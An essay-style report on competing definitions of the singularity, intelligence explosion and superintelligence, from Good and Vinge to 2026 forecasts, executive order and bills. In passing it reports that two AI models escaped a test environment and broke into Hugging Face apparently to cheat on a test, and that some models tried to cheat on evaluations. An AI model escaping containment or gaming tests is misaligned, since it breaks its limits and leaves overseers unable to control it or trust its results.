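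One skill that self-improvement surely needs is prediction. Benthall models a machine that starts with some beliefs, its *prior*, and updates them perfectly or imperfectly as data come in. It could try to predict better in four ways:

- It could calculate more accurately, but no calculation can be more than perfectly accurate.
- It could calculate faster, but only up to the limit of its hardware.
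- It could start from a better prior, but it has no basis for choosing one except the data it already uses.
- It could collect better data, but this depends on the outside world.

Benthall concludes that a machine can't do much to improve its predictions just by modifying itself, and that this makes an explosion unlikely.

The analysis identifies real limits but doesn't show that any machine is near them. A program that makes many errors could still calculate much more accurately. The claim about priors also depends on treating the machine as an isolated, ideal reasoner. Engineers routinely compare designs for a learning program and keep the one that learns best, which amounts to using evidence to choose a better prior. A machine that designs its successor could do the same. Benthall accepts that it might also obtain more hardware and data, though the cost could rise as the easy sources run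 out. Those costs are a better reason to doubt an intelligence explosion than the limits on perfect reasoning are.

### Wisdom, happiness and other things that may not follow

Even if *G* explodes, the *H* we care about may not. Loose tracking guarantees that *H* will eventually pass any level, but not that it will do so quickly. For example, if *H* is the base-10 logarithm of *G*, and *G* grows by 10% a generation, *H* rises at a steady rate of about one point every 24 generations.

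Some kinds of *H* may hardly rise at all. Chalmers expects intelligence to correlate well with a capacity such as calculation and less well with wisdom. Correlations among people are weak evidence about machines, which can combine abilities in ways that people don't. A machine might become a superb programmer without getting any better at judging when to start a war or whether to trust somebody.

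Chalmers replies that *G* doesn't have to track *H* itself, only the capacity to create systems that have *H*. Better designers aren't necessarily happier, but they may be better at creating happy systems if they choose to. Similarly, a machine with poor judgement might design a wise one.

This works best when the designer can recognise success. A weak chess player can write a program that beats grandmasters, because the rules determine who has won and the program can practise against itself. Nobody has a comparable test for wisdom. The results of wise decisions may take decades to appear, and people disagree about which results are good. A designer that couldn't tell wise advice from clever advice might build a long series of machines that became increasingly persuasive but no wiser.

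### AI research as a test of G

The best candidate for *G* today is skill at AI research, because it directly produces better AI. Ord lists early examples of AI contributing to this research. Systems found better ways to train neural networks in 2016 and to multiply matrices in 2022, and by 2026 they were writing code for new AI systems and running experiments to improve them. People still take part, so for now *G* belongs to a laboratory of people and machines rather than to a machine alone.

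A natural unit for this *G* is how many times faster a laboratory makes progress than it would without AI. METR's finding that AI has probably helped to double the pace of progress at Anthropic suggests a *G* near 2. The true figure could be somewhat higher, because AI already helped a little in the earlier period, or lower, because AI didn't cause all of the acceleration.

This is much more relevant evidence than Turing's computer, because the systems that people designed are now helping to design others. It supports the claim that better AI speeds up AI research. The proportionality thesis is a stronger claim, and testing it takes at least three measurements. Suppose a laboratory with a *G* of 1.5 builds models that raise its *G* to 2, an increase of a third. Strict tracking requires the improved laboratory to be able to build models that raise its *G* by at least another third, to 2.67.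 If it could reach only 2.3, the thesis would be false for that step. METR's plausible range for the current acceleration is much wider than the difference between 2.3 and 2.67 that would decide the matter.

Bottlenecks could also stop the rise. Thorstad notes that if nine-tenths of a process becomes faster and the rest can't, the whole process can become at most ten times as fast. By the same arithmetic, if AI alone has doubled a laboratory's speed, the work it hasn't accelerated took at most half of the original time, or at most a third if AI alone has tripled the speed.

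Some of that remaining work, such as designing new evaluations, probably needs judgement, and the models in METR's tests did such work badly. If it takes up a fifth of a laboratory's time, AI can make the laboratory at most five times as fast until AI can do that work too.

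## What counts as a singularity under each definition

In mathematics, a singularity is a point where a quantity stops behaving normally, often because it becomes infinite, as 1/*x* does when *x* reaches 0. In 2026 some of the best-known people in AI said that a technological singularity had begun. Since nothing about AI had become infinite, they must have been using the word in a non-mathematical sense, and they didn't all mean the same thing by it.

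### Where the word comes from

In 1958 the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam recalled a conversation with John von Neumann about the ever faster progress of technology. Ulam wrote that this progress seemed to be leading to an "essential singularity" in human history, after which life could no longer go on as before. The passage, which Chalmers quotes, doesn't mention intelligent machines.

Vinge, who introduced the term in its modern sense in 1983, thought von Neumann had only normal progress in mind. In his 1993 essay, a singularity is the point where "our old models must be discarded" because minds greater than ours have appeared. Vinge calls superhumanity the essence of the event. Without it, people would get "a glut of technical riches, never properly absorbed".

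The inventor Ray Kurzweil popularized the word "singularity" with a book in 2005. According to *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026), Kurzweil predicted that AI would reach human level around 2029 and keep accelerating until people and computers essentially merged around 2045. His singularity therefore comes about 16 years after human-level AI, while Vinge's comes as soon as machines surpass us, which Vinge expected between 2005 and 2030. The two forecasts are about different events, so both could be right.

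Chalmers distinguishes three senses of the word:

- In the *loose* sense, technology changes ever more rapidly, with unpredictable consequences.
- In the *core* sense, machines design better machines, as Good described, and an intelligence explosion follows.
- In the *very strict* sense, speed and intelligence both become infinite.

Chalmers uses the core sense. A later reply by Chalmers to critics adds that the increase must be rapid and must reach superintelligence.

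### An explosion that never reaches infinity

Hutter reserves "singularity" for an "infinite change of an observable quantity in finite time". He therefore distinguishes an *intelligence explosion*, in which intelligence only has to go far beyond the human level, from an *intelligence singularity*, in which it becomes infinite in finite time.

If intelligence, on some agreed scale, grew tenfold every year, it would reach ten billion times its starting value after ten years. That would be an explosion but not a mathematical singularity, because intelligence would still be finite on every date. A mathematical singularity requires growth without limit as a finite date approaches, as in hyperbolic growth.

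A mathematical singularity can also occur without an explosion, as in Hutter's example of a chess score that becomes infinite when play is perfect.

Hutter's own definition is problematic because it includes the word "observable", and he argues that outsiders would lose track of the machines before their intelligence became infinite. If the machines turned more and more matter into computers, people would also have to compete with them for resources, and might only be able to flee.

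Speed is easier to observe, at least for a while. Hutter compares a speed singularity to a fall into a black hole, with the roles reversed. An astronaut who falls in reaches the centre in a finite time by their own watch, while a distant observer sees them slow down and never cross the edge. In a speed singularity, the people outside reach the final date after a finite time, while the machines inside experience an infinite amount of time before it.

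Genewein and colleagues, including Hutter, share his view that only hyperbolic growth produces an actual singularity. They add that people now commonly use the word for the outcome of any rapid AI takeoff.

### Three schools and a template

Yudkowsky (2007) sorts discussions of the singularity into three schools, each with a modest core claim and a strong one.

| School | Core claim | Strong claim |
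|---|---|---|
| Accelerating change (Kurzweil) | Technology feeds on itself, so change speeds up | Progress follows smooth curves, so we can date future inventions |
| Event horizon (Vinge) | Minds above the human level will make the future different in kind | That future is absolutely unpredictable |
| Intelligence explosion (Good, Yudkowsky) | Minds that can improve minds create a feedback loop | Each improvement triggers more than one other, until physical limits intervene |

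The core claims support each other, but the strong claims conflict. For example, a forecast that extends today's curve of computing power to 2099, well past the arrival of superhuman AI, contradicts the event horizon school, which says nobody can predict what such minds will do. It also contradicts the intelligence explosion school, which expects them to make the curve much steeper.

Yudkowsky rejects another definition, which places the singularity at the moment when technology develops fastest, just before it starts to slow down. Nothing interesting follows from reaching that moment. Sales of almost any successful product go through a similar moment of fastest growth, and it can come at a low level as easily as a high one.

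Eden and colleagues (2012) offered something closer to a template. In Thorstad's account of it, a singularity hypothesis names a quantity and claims that its growth will accelerate, and that this will lead to a discontinuity in human history. The template is useful because anyone who follows it has to state what is supposed to be growing. But the quantity can be anything, even something unrelated to intelligence. A narrower version requires superintelligence as well as acceleration and discontinuity.

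Transpolitica's *What is the Singularity?* gives one of the few definitions with a time limit. An event counts as a singularity only if AIs "comprehensively more intelligent than humans" trigger an unprecedented break in history, the change takes at most about a decade, and its outcome is practically impossible to foresee.

### Four test cases

Imagine four possible futures:

- **Billions of experts.** Machines become as intelligent as the most intelligent human and then stop improving, but there are billions of them.
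- **Fast minds.** Minds of human ability run faster and faster without limit, but grow no wiser.
- **Slow ascent.** The intelligence of machines rises far above ours, but this takes two centuries.
- **Monthly doubling.** The world's economic output doubles every month, although no mind is superhuman.

In the table, the event horizon school is under Vinge and the intelligence explosion school is under Chalmers's core sense. A "yes" assumes the machines take part in the economy and research.

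| Definition | Billions of experts | Fast minds | Slow ascent | Monthly doubling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Von Neumann | yes | yes | yes, in the end | yes |
| Vinge | only as a group | yes, weakly | yes | no |
| Accelerating change | yes | yes | if the pace keeps rising | yes |
| Chalmers, loose | yes | yes | doubtful | yes |
| Chalmers, core | no | no | too slow | no |
| Chalmers, very strict | no | no | no | no |
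| Hutter, intelligence explosion | no | no | too slow | no |
| Hutter, singularity | no | if infinite by some date | no | no |
| Eden and colleagues | yes | yes | doubtful | yes |
| Transpolitica | no | doubtful | no | no |

A billion expert machines could form 50,000 teams of 20,000, each about as large as the groups of experts in DeepMind's test for superintelligence. Science and work would change enormously, so this would count as a singularity in von Neumann's sense. It would not be an intelligence explosion in Chalmers's sense, because no single machine would surpass the cleverest person. Whether it would meet Vinge's definition depends on how closely the machines work together, because his 1993 essay lists large computer networks that "wake up" as one way superhuman intelligence could appear.

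The two strictest definitions differ on whether fast minds can count as a singularity. Chalmers requires both speed and intelligence to become infinite, so speed alone isn't enough. Hutter requires only one observable quantity to become infinite. Growth without limit doesn't guarantee even this, since a speed that doubles every year is finite on every date. Vinge would call fast minds weakly superhuman, though he thought strongly superhuman minds were a better guide to life after the singularity.

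In the slow ascent, machines end up as far above human intelligence as they would in an explosion. If they reached 100 times the human level in 200 years, their intelligence would grow by 2.3% a year, about as fast as an ordinary economy. Chalmers allows decades for each step from human-level AI to superintelligence, while Transpolitica allows one decade for the whole process. Vinge's definition sets no time limit, although he expected the change to be faster than any earlier technical revolution.

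So whether the slow ascent counts as a singularity depends on how much time people have to react, not on how intelligent the machines become. That time matters because a society with two centuries can change its laws and schools many times. But someone who wants to know whether people will still be in charge in 2300 has nearly as much reason to worry about a slow ascent as about a fast one.

Past jumps in economic growth make monthly doubling more plausible than it sounds. Hutter reports Robin Hanson's estimates that the economy doubled every 250,000 years before farming, every 900 years after it, and every 15 years since the Industrial Revolution. Growth therefore sped up about 280-fold in the first jump and 60-fold in the second. Another jump of similar size would shorten the doubling time to between three weeks and three months. Hanson thought superhuman machines might cause it, but robots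 of ordinary ability that build more robots could perhaps do the same.

An economy that doubles every month grows 4,096-fold in a year. Human affairs as we know them could hardly continue, so this growth meets von Neumann's definition. Vinge would see it as the glut of technical riches. Hutter suggests that growth that stops well short of the physical limits might be better described as a phase transition, in which the economy changes from one growth rate to another.

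### People who say it has begun

Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, opens his June 2025 essay *The Gentle Singularity* with the words "We are past the event horizon; the takeoff has started." He notes that researchers already use AI to do AI research faster, and calls this "a larval version of recursive self-improvement". He writes that the singularity happens "bit by bit", and expects that people in the 2030s will still love their families, play games and swim in lakes.

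Altman uses "singularity" mainly in the accelerating-change sense, and adds the early stages of Good's feedback loop. He describes progress as one smooth exponential curve, which always looks vertical ahead and flat behind. This is true of exponential curves, but it makes it hard to say when anything began. If a quantity grows tenfold a year, the gain over the next year is always ten times the gain over the past year, so no date on the curve stands out.

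A year later, in July 2026, Altman said on a podcast, "We are now, like, in the singularity," adding that "this is the moment". Days earlier, OpenAI had disclosed that two of its models had escaped from a test environment and broken into the AI platform Hugging Face, apparently to cheat on the test. ABC News' *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman claims AI singularity has arrived* (2026) defines the singularity as the point at which AI can improve itself and may become difficult to control, but Altman's quoted remarks don't include a definition.

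Elon Musk said in January 2026 that "we have entered" the singularity, which he described as "a point of no return, similar to an event horizon" (LaPresse, 2026). In February he called a social network for AI agents the beginning of the singularity (Ma, 2026). In July he said again that we were in it.

The comparison with an event horizon makes the claim weaker than it sounds. A black hole's event horizon is the boundary from which nothing can return, and the singularity lies further in, so someone who has crossed the horizon is bound to reach the singularity but hasn't reached it yet. Hutter had already considered in 2012 that a singularity might be unavoidable, because governments find it so hard to resist technology and market forces. If a singularity is defined as the point of no return, we may have been in one for decades without anyone having built a superhuman machine.

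In May 2026 Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, closed a product launch by saying that we are "at the foothills of the singularity". He then told an interviewer that, in his interpretation, the word "means the era that we're in", as Albergotti (2026) reports in *DeepMind founder Demis Hassabis on what Google AI products say about ‘singularity’*. Under that definition, nothing could show that we aren't in the singularity. But the word "foothills" implies that he presumably also expects something much larger.

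Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, told economists and bankers at an IMF meeting in October that the singularity had begun. In *Import AI 477*, Clark (2026) says that we are evidently in its "early stages", because AI has started to work at the frontier of science, sometimes autonomously. This is evidence of accelerating change. A short story by Clark from November comes closer to Vinge's sense of the singularity. In the story, set in 2033, a treaty forbids machines to use a new scientific principle until people can explain it. The machines use each discovery to build instruments for the next, so people have to understand an ever longer chain of discoveries, and the highest achievement for a human scientist is to translate what the machines have found.

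凤凰网's *AI奇点已经到来？* (2026), a Chinese report that retells the story, also describes the chart behind Musk's latest announcement. The chart shows how many well-known mathematical problems have been solved since 1880. By 26 November 2026 the total was 333, including 149 solved that year, mostly with AI's help. Someone asked whether this meant we had entered the singularity, and Musk replied "Yes".

The other 184 problems took about 146 years to solve, so the rate in 2026 was more than 100 times the earlier average, though the chart counts a minor puzzle the same as a famous conjecture. But a list of 333 problems can't show that a quantity is growing toward infinity, or that the systems that solved some of them surpass people at other things.

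### People who deny it

Brian Jackson, a technology analyst whom Quiroz-Gutierrez interviewed, thinks a singularity requires that people lose control of AI and that AI sets its own goals and can sustain itself. The Hugging Face break-in didn't qualify, because the models were pursuing a task that people had given them and OpenAI could still shut them down. None of the older definitions mentions independent goals, and a machine could far surpass every human and design its own successors while doing exactly what it was told.

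The psychologist and AI critic Gary Marcus complains that the people who announce the singularity never define it. (Musk and Hassabis had at least offered descriptions.) Marcus, in *Sorry, Sam and Elon, we have not reached the Singularity*, therefore tries several definitions and finds that none fits:

- People can still switch the systems off, so technology hasn't moved beyond human control.
- People haven't merged with computers, as Kurzweil predicted.
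- The future hasn't become impossible to foresee.
- AI doesn't surpass people at everything, as Good's machine would. Of ten difficult tasks that Marcus had listed for a bet, he thought that current AI could do no more than two.

This is the most careful of the denials because it has a separate answer for each definition. The count of two tasks predates the results of autumn 2026, but the general conclusion about Good's machine still holds because the models' abilities remain very uneven.

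Riemer and Peter (2026), in *Sam Altman says we’re ‘in the singularity’ with AI*, say that the term singularity "has a precise meaning", which they attribute to Vinge. It requires machines to exceed human intelligence and to improve themselves repeatedly. Riemer and Peter think that today's models do neither. A model's parameters stay fixed while it runs, so the model that broke into Hugging Face learned nothing from the break-in. A more capable model requires another training run, which people have to start.

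The point about fixed parameters is correct, but it isn't an objection to Good, whose machines design successors and needn't change themselves. If one model does most of the work of building the next, Good's loop is running even though each model's parameters stay fixed. A better objection is that people still start and direct the training. Riemer and Peter also argue that there is no single scale of intelligence, so it makes no sense to ask whether people or AI models are more intelligent. If they are right, it also makes no sense to say that AI has failed to exceed us, and no machine could ever meet their definition of a singularity.

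### Late 2026 as a fifth case

| Definition | Is it met in late 2026? |
|---|---|
| Von Neumann | not yet, since most human affairs continue |
| Vinge | no, since AI is ahead of people only in some subjects |
| Accelerating change | yes |
| Chalmers, loose | arguably |
| Chalmers, core | no, though it may be at an early stage |
| Chalmers, very strict | no |
| Hutter, intelligence explosion | no, for the same reason as Vinge |
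| Hutter, singularity | no |
| Eden and colleagues | growth has accelerated, but a break in history is disputed |
| Transpolitica | no |

The accelerating-change definition used by Kurzweil's school is the most clearly met but the least informative. The school holds that change is faster today than it was 500 years ago, and was faster then than 5,000 years ago. On that view, people have been living through accelerating change for all of recorded history.

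VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026) judged in late November that "the threshold has clearly been crossed", but that this is not yet a post-human singularity, because people still set the agenda, supply the first strategies and have to make sense of the results. Making sense of the results is becoming harder. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Anthropic's Claude helped to produce first appeared as about 17 million lines of computer code, without an ordinary paper. Mathematicians have since cut it to about 76,000 lines and begun to write explanations that people can read, so people are so far still following the work, but with a delay.

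Chalmers's core sense is the hardest to judge. AI has probably helped to double the pace of AI research at Anthropic, which is the kind of feedback Good described. But an explosion has to end far above the human level, and nobody can yet know whether this one will. If progress levels off in 2028, the events of 2026 will have been the steep part of an S-shaped curve. Hassabis allowed for this at Stanford in June by putting his claim in the future tense. He thinks that in ten years "we'll realize" that we were standing in the foothills (Stanford Graduate School of Business, 2026).

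### Words and facts

Some of the dispute is only about what the word "singularity" should cover. Altman and his critics at the University of Sydney, Riemer and Peter, agree about more than their headlines suggest. Riemer and Peter accept that AI helps to generate training data and to write the code around a model. Altman accepts in his essay that this isn't the same as a system that updates its own code without people. They disagree about whether such partial self-improvement counts as a singularity. Jackson and Altman could similarly agree on everything that happened at Hugging Face and still disagree about what to call it.

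Other disagreements are about machines, companies and governments, so no choice of definition will settle them. Marcus thinks superintelligence will most likely not arrive this decade, while Altman wrote in 2025 that humanity was already close to building it. Marcus also says people can still shut AI down if they want to, but Musk's phrase "point of no return" implies that in practice they can't.

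Changing the test after the result is in can also make a factual question look like a verbal one. Aaronson (2026), in *The Age of Wonders and Terrors*, recalls that twenty years ago many computer scientists dismissed fears of an AI takeover by naming warning signs that would come first. AI agents would break out of containment and hack websites, and AI would solve some of the most famous open problems in mathematics. Both have now happened, and Aaronson has no patience with sceptics who respond by naming a new sign. Believers can make the opposite mistake. Quiroz-Gutierrez notes that on Altman's gradual version, each new ability could count as another sign that the transformation has arrived.

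Hassabis's prediction is easier to test. He says artificial general intelligence could have ten times the impact of the Industrial Revolution and arrive ten times faster. If the Industrial Revolution took about a century, this change would take about a decade. "Impact" has no agreed unit, but economists could compare growth in output or life expectancy over the two periods without deciding whether the second is a singularity.

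## Definitions of superintelligence in forecasts, pledges and law

Most forecasts about advanced AI name a kind of machine and a date, so nobody can check them without agreeing on what counts as that machine. Digg reported that on 25 November 2026 Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, put the chance of "Minimal AGI" before 2028 at over 50%, with a provisional estimate of 65%. In June of that year, the Forecasting Research Institute published *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, in which the median expert expected a different milestone in 2050 and the median superforecaster (someone with an unusually good record of predicting world events) expected it in 2047.

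### Two forecasts more than twenty years apart

Legg defines Minimal AGI as an artificial agent that can do the kinds of mental task people typically can. The institute asked the panel about AI that outperforms 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. A typical person can't practise tax law at all, let alone better than nine out of ten tax lawyers. Both forecasts could therefore be right, with Minimal AGI arriving in 2027 and the AI the panel was asked about in 2050.

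The word "every" pushes the panel's date back, because the slowest occupation determines it. Most of the effect on work could come much earlier.

Unlike Legg's estimate, the panel's dates are also conditional on the milestone coming this century. An expert who answers 2050, and thinks there is an 80% chance of the milestone coming this century, gives it only a 40% chance by 2050, so without the condition that expert's median would be later.

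Someone would have to ask the same people both questions to find out how much of the gap comes from the definitions. If the panel expected Minimal AGI in 2038, for example, the definitions would explain about 12 years of the gap, and disagreement between the forecasters would explain the other ten or so.

Wording alone can shift forecasts by decades. Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024). They asked some when machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people, and the combined forecast gave a 50% chance by 2047. They asked others when machines could do the same for every occupation, and the 50% date was 2116. An occupation is made up of tasks, so the second milestone should come no later than the first. The 69-year difference suggests that many respondents had no settled view of either date.

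The forecasters differ too. Legg works for a company that builds these systems, so he may know more about unreleased models, but he also has more reason to be optimistic about them. The panel answered in April and May, before the autumn's mathematical results. If machines went from typical to expert ability as quickly as Go programs passed the professionals, the definitions would explain only a year or two of the gap between the forecasts. The models' uneven abilities make a longer delay between typical and expert ability more likely, but nobody knows how long.

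### Good and Vinge by their own definitions

Good thought it more likely than not that an ultraintelligent machine would exist before the end of the twentieth century. No such machine existed by then, and none exists now. The forecast would also have failed under a weaker definition, because in 2000 no machine matched an average adult across most mental tasks. Deep Blue had beaten Kasparov, but it could only play chess. Good gave a probability, though, and forecasts made at 55% should be wrong nearly half the time.

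Vinge wrote in 1993 that he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030. It did not arrive before 2005, and 2030 is four years away. His definition does not specify how far the intelligence must exceed a human's, and one of the routes he listed was a connection between people and computers so close that the users would count as superhuman. A mathematician working with today's models can prove theorems that no unaided mathematician has proved. Someone applying the definition loosely might therefore say that the event has already happened, though a stricter judge would wait for a machine that surpasses people in general.

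The same essay predicts that people would have the *technological means* to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years, that is, by 2023. This prediction is harder to judge, because if someone builds such a machine in 2029 using only the chips and methods of 2023, the prediction will have been correct, but nobody could have known it in 2023.

### The Statement on Superintelligence

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of powerful technologies, published the Statement on Superintelligence. Its introduction describes superintelligence as AI that can "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks". The signatories call for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence" until there is broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably, and strong public support. The Office of Senator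 Sanders' bill, the *AI Data Center Moratorium*, quotes this demand and names the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio among its supporters.

That is close to Bostrom's definition, and no system of late 2026 meets it. But the signatories want to prohibit *development*, which takes place before the system exists. A company that trains a larger model may not know until afterwards whether the model meets the definition. The Statement contains no rule for deciding which training runs to stop. A law would need such a rule, but a pledge doesn't, since its purpose is to show how many people share a concern.

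### Two bills in Congress

Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, a Republican and a Democrat, introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act in September 2025. It defines artificial superintelligence as AI that has, or could easily be modified to have, all of these characteristics:

- It can operate autonomously and effectively for long periods in open-ended environments, in pursuit of broad objectives.
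- It can match or exceed human cognitive performance across most domains or tasks.
- It may be able to modify or enhance its own functions in ways that could plausibly get around human control.

The bill would have the Department of Energy test advanced AI and propose options for government oversight in case superintelligence seemed likely to arise, but it wouldn't ban such a system.

The second condition is much weaker than the Statement's, because a machine only has to match people, and only on a majority of tasks. The bill doesn't specify which people. If it means ordinary adults, this condition describes what researchers call AGI. The other two conditions exclude some machines that the Statement covers, such as a system that only answers questions and can't change itself but is far more intelligent than any person.

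Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar went further in September 2026 with a bill that would ban superintelligence permanently. Their summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, applies the term to systems that "match or exceed" human performance across "a broad range of domains or tasks". The bill's own definition covers only systems that beat human performance in most domains or tasks, according to *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026).

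This small change could decide whether the ban covers products already on sale. Sanders announced the plan on the day OpenAI released Astra, which the company's president, Greg Brockman, said might be powerful enough to qualify as AGI, as Axios reported in *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026). If he was right, Astra matched people across a broad range of tasks and would be an illegal superintelligence under the summary, whereas under the bill prosecutors would have to show that it was better than people at most tasks.

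Both versions also cover any system able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. A system has to meet only one of the two tests, so a program that could only design and release deadly viruses might count as a superintelligence. That may be sensible in a law about danger, but it means "superintelligence" no longer implies general intelligence.

According to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026), Casar told reporters that the bill also bans systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics", which include the ability to deceive people or to modify their own functions. This provision could reach more of today's models than either test, since some have already tried to cheat on evaluations.

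### The order to say "Super Intelligence"

On 22 September, the day before Sanders and Casar unveiled their bill, President Donald Trump told the UN General Assembly that he would call AI "superintelligence", because the word artificial "makes it sound fake". He then held an online poll, in which 65% of more than 50,000 votes went to "super" rather than "superior" intelligence, as Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’*. A week after the speech he signed Executive Order 14434, *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (White House, 2026).

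The order requires federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" or "SI" instead of "Artificial Intelligence" or "AI" in letters, websites, reports and other official documents. Under a clause quoted in Inside the Suits' *The government stops saying AI* (2026), they also "will not acknowledge the usage" of the old terms. The law firm Wiley explains in *Executive Order Rebrands AI as “Super Intelligence”* (2026) that existing laws, regulations and contracts keep their wording.

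The order uses the definition of AI already in federal law, which is a machine-based system that can, for objectives people have set, "make predictions, recommendations, or decisions influencing real or virtual environments". CounselStack's *15 U.S.C. · Chapter 119* gives the rest of the provision, under which such systems perceive an environment, automatically build a model of it and use the model to work out options.

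A spam filter that learns from examples fits this description. It pursues a goal that people chose, builds a model of what spam looks like and decides which messages to hide. The definition includes no comparison with human ability, so a system could be worse than every person at every task and still count as Super Intelligence in the official sense. A strict reading might even exclude a far more intelligent machine that pursued only its own goals.

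| Text | What a system must be able to do | Are the best models of late 2026 covered? |
|---|---|---|
| Statement on Superintelligence | significantly outperform all humans at essentially all cognitive tasks | no |
| Hawley–Blumenthal bill | match people at most tasks, act autonomously and possibly modify itself beyond control | arguably |
| Sanders–Casar summary | match people across a broad range of tasks, or disempower humanity | probably |
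| Sanders–Casar bill | beat people at most tasks, or destroy or disempower humanity | arguably |
| Executive order | make predictions, recommendations or decisions for human objectives | yes, along with spam filters |

The order gave Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, 60 days to propose a legal definition of Super Intelligence, so the proposal was due on 28 November. *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026), published on 6 December, mentions no new definition and still quotes the borrowed one. Kratsios has to send the proposal to the president but doesn't have to publish it, so there may be a draft the public hasn't seen.

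Federal agencies have been using both "Super Intelligence" and "AI". Giella found that the State Department calls Pax Silica, its programme to secure AI supply chains, a "flagship effort on Super Intelligence" but uses "AI" four times on the same page. The Department of Energy announced awards for Super Intelligence in science, but half of the 12 projects listed for its Office of Science have "AI" in their names. The Federal Trade Commission wrote "superintelligence" as one word, the usual spelling for the hypothetical kind, according to Newsroom America's *MIT Technology Review Reports Trump's "Super Intelligence" Rebrand Meets Uneven Adoption* (2026).

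Some officials have refused to change their terminology. Governor Gavin Newsom ordered California's agencies to keep using the term "artificial intelligence". Representative Ted Lieu expects Congress to reserve "SI" for models that have reached or are close to reaching superintelligence.

### One word for a spam filter and a hypothetical mind

In November Trump wrote that he was "100% in favor of Super Intelligence", while Sanders wants to ban superintelligence. They disagree about regulation, but these positions are compatible if Trump means AI in general. Casar has said that the bill would not pause all AI systems, and he hopes the technology will bring medical breakthroughs. A voter who knows only the federal vocabulary could easily think that the bill would outlaw chatbots.

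The shared name also makes it harder to apply the Statement's condition of strong public support. If pollsters ask whether companies should be allowed to develop superintelligence, people who think of the assistant on their phone may say yes, while people who think of a mind that outperforms all of humanity may say no. If the official use of the word spreads, support could rise without anyone becoming more willing to accept such a mind.

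Warnings about superintelligence also become less clear when government websites describe existing software as Super Intelligence. Giella quotes Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, who doubts that people could control a superintelligence "1000x smarter" than humans in every field. A reader who has seen those websites might reasonably conclude that superintelligence already exists and is under control.

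Courts should have less trouble, because a law normally defines its own terms. Disputes are more likely over company policies and contracts. Dickey's *AI by any other name?* advises organisations to prepare for two vocabularies that may refer to the same systems in some settings but not in others. If a supplier promised in 2025 never to provide "superintelligence", and a federal customer now asks for an "SI-powered" product, both sides need to know that the two terms mean different things.

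### Loose terms and testable thresholds

A loose public term has advantages. Many people can support a pledge against superintelligence even if they disagree about whether the margin should be twice the gap between experts and professionals. A precise threshold would also encourage companies to stop just below it, or to design systems that score below it but are just as dangerous. Nobody knows how to measure intelligence far above the human level, so a number could give a false impression of precision.

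These advantages disappear in criminal law. The Sanders–Casar bill has penalties of up to 20 years in prison, as Cappelletti (2026) reports in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, and American courts can strike down a criminal law that is too vague for people to know what it forbids. "Most domains" is vague in this way. If a regulator lists ten domains and a machine beats people in six, the machine counts as a superintelligence. If three of those six are branches of mathematics and the regulator combines them into one, the machine is ahead in only four of eight domains and no longer counts.

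The bill's temporary pause has a more testable threshold: it applies to systems trained with at least 10<sup>25</sup> operations. A company can calculate this number before it starts training, so it knows whether the pause applies. But the number measures computing, not ability. If better algorithms cut the computing needed for a given ability by two-thirds each year, then in three years a model as capable as one at the threshold today will need a twenty-seventh as many operations, and the pause won't apply to it.

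A workable law would probably need both a computing threshold and tests of ability. Regulators could use the threshold to decide which models to examine, and then test those models for specific abilities, such as designing weapons or carrying out AI research without people. Neither step would require them to decide whether a model was superintelligent. They would have to lower the threshold as algorithms improved and replace ability tests that had become too easy.
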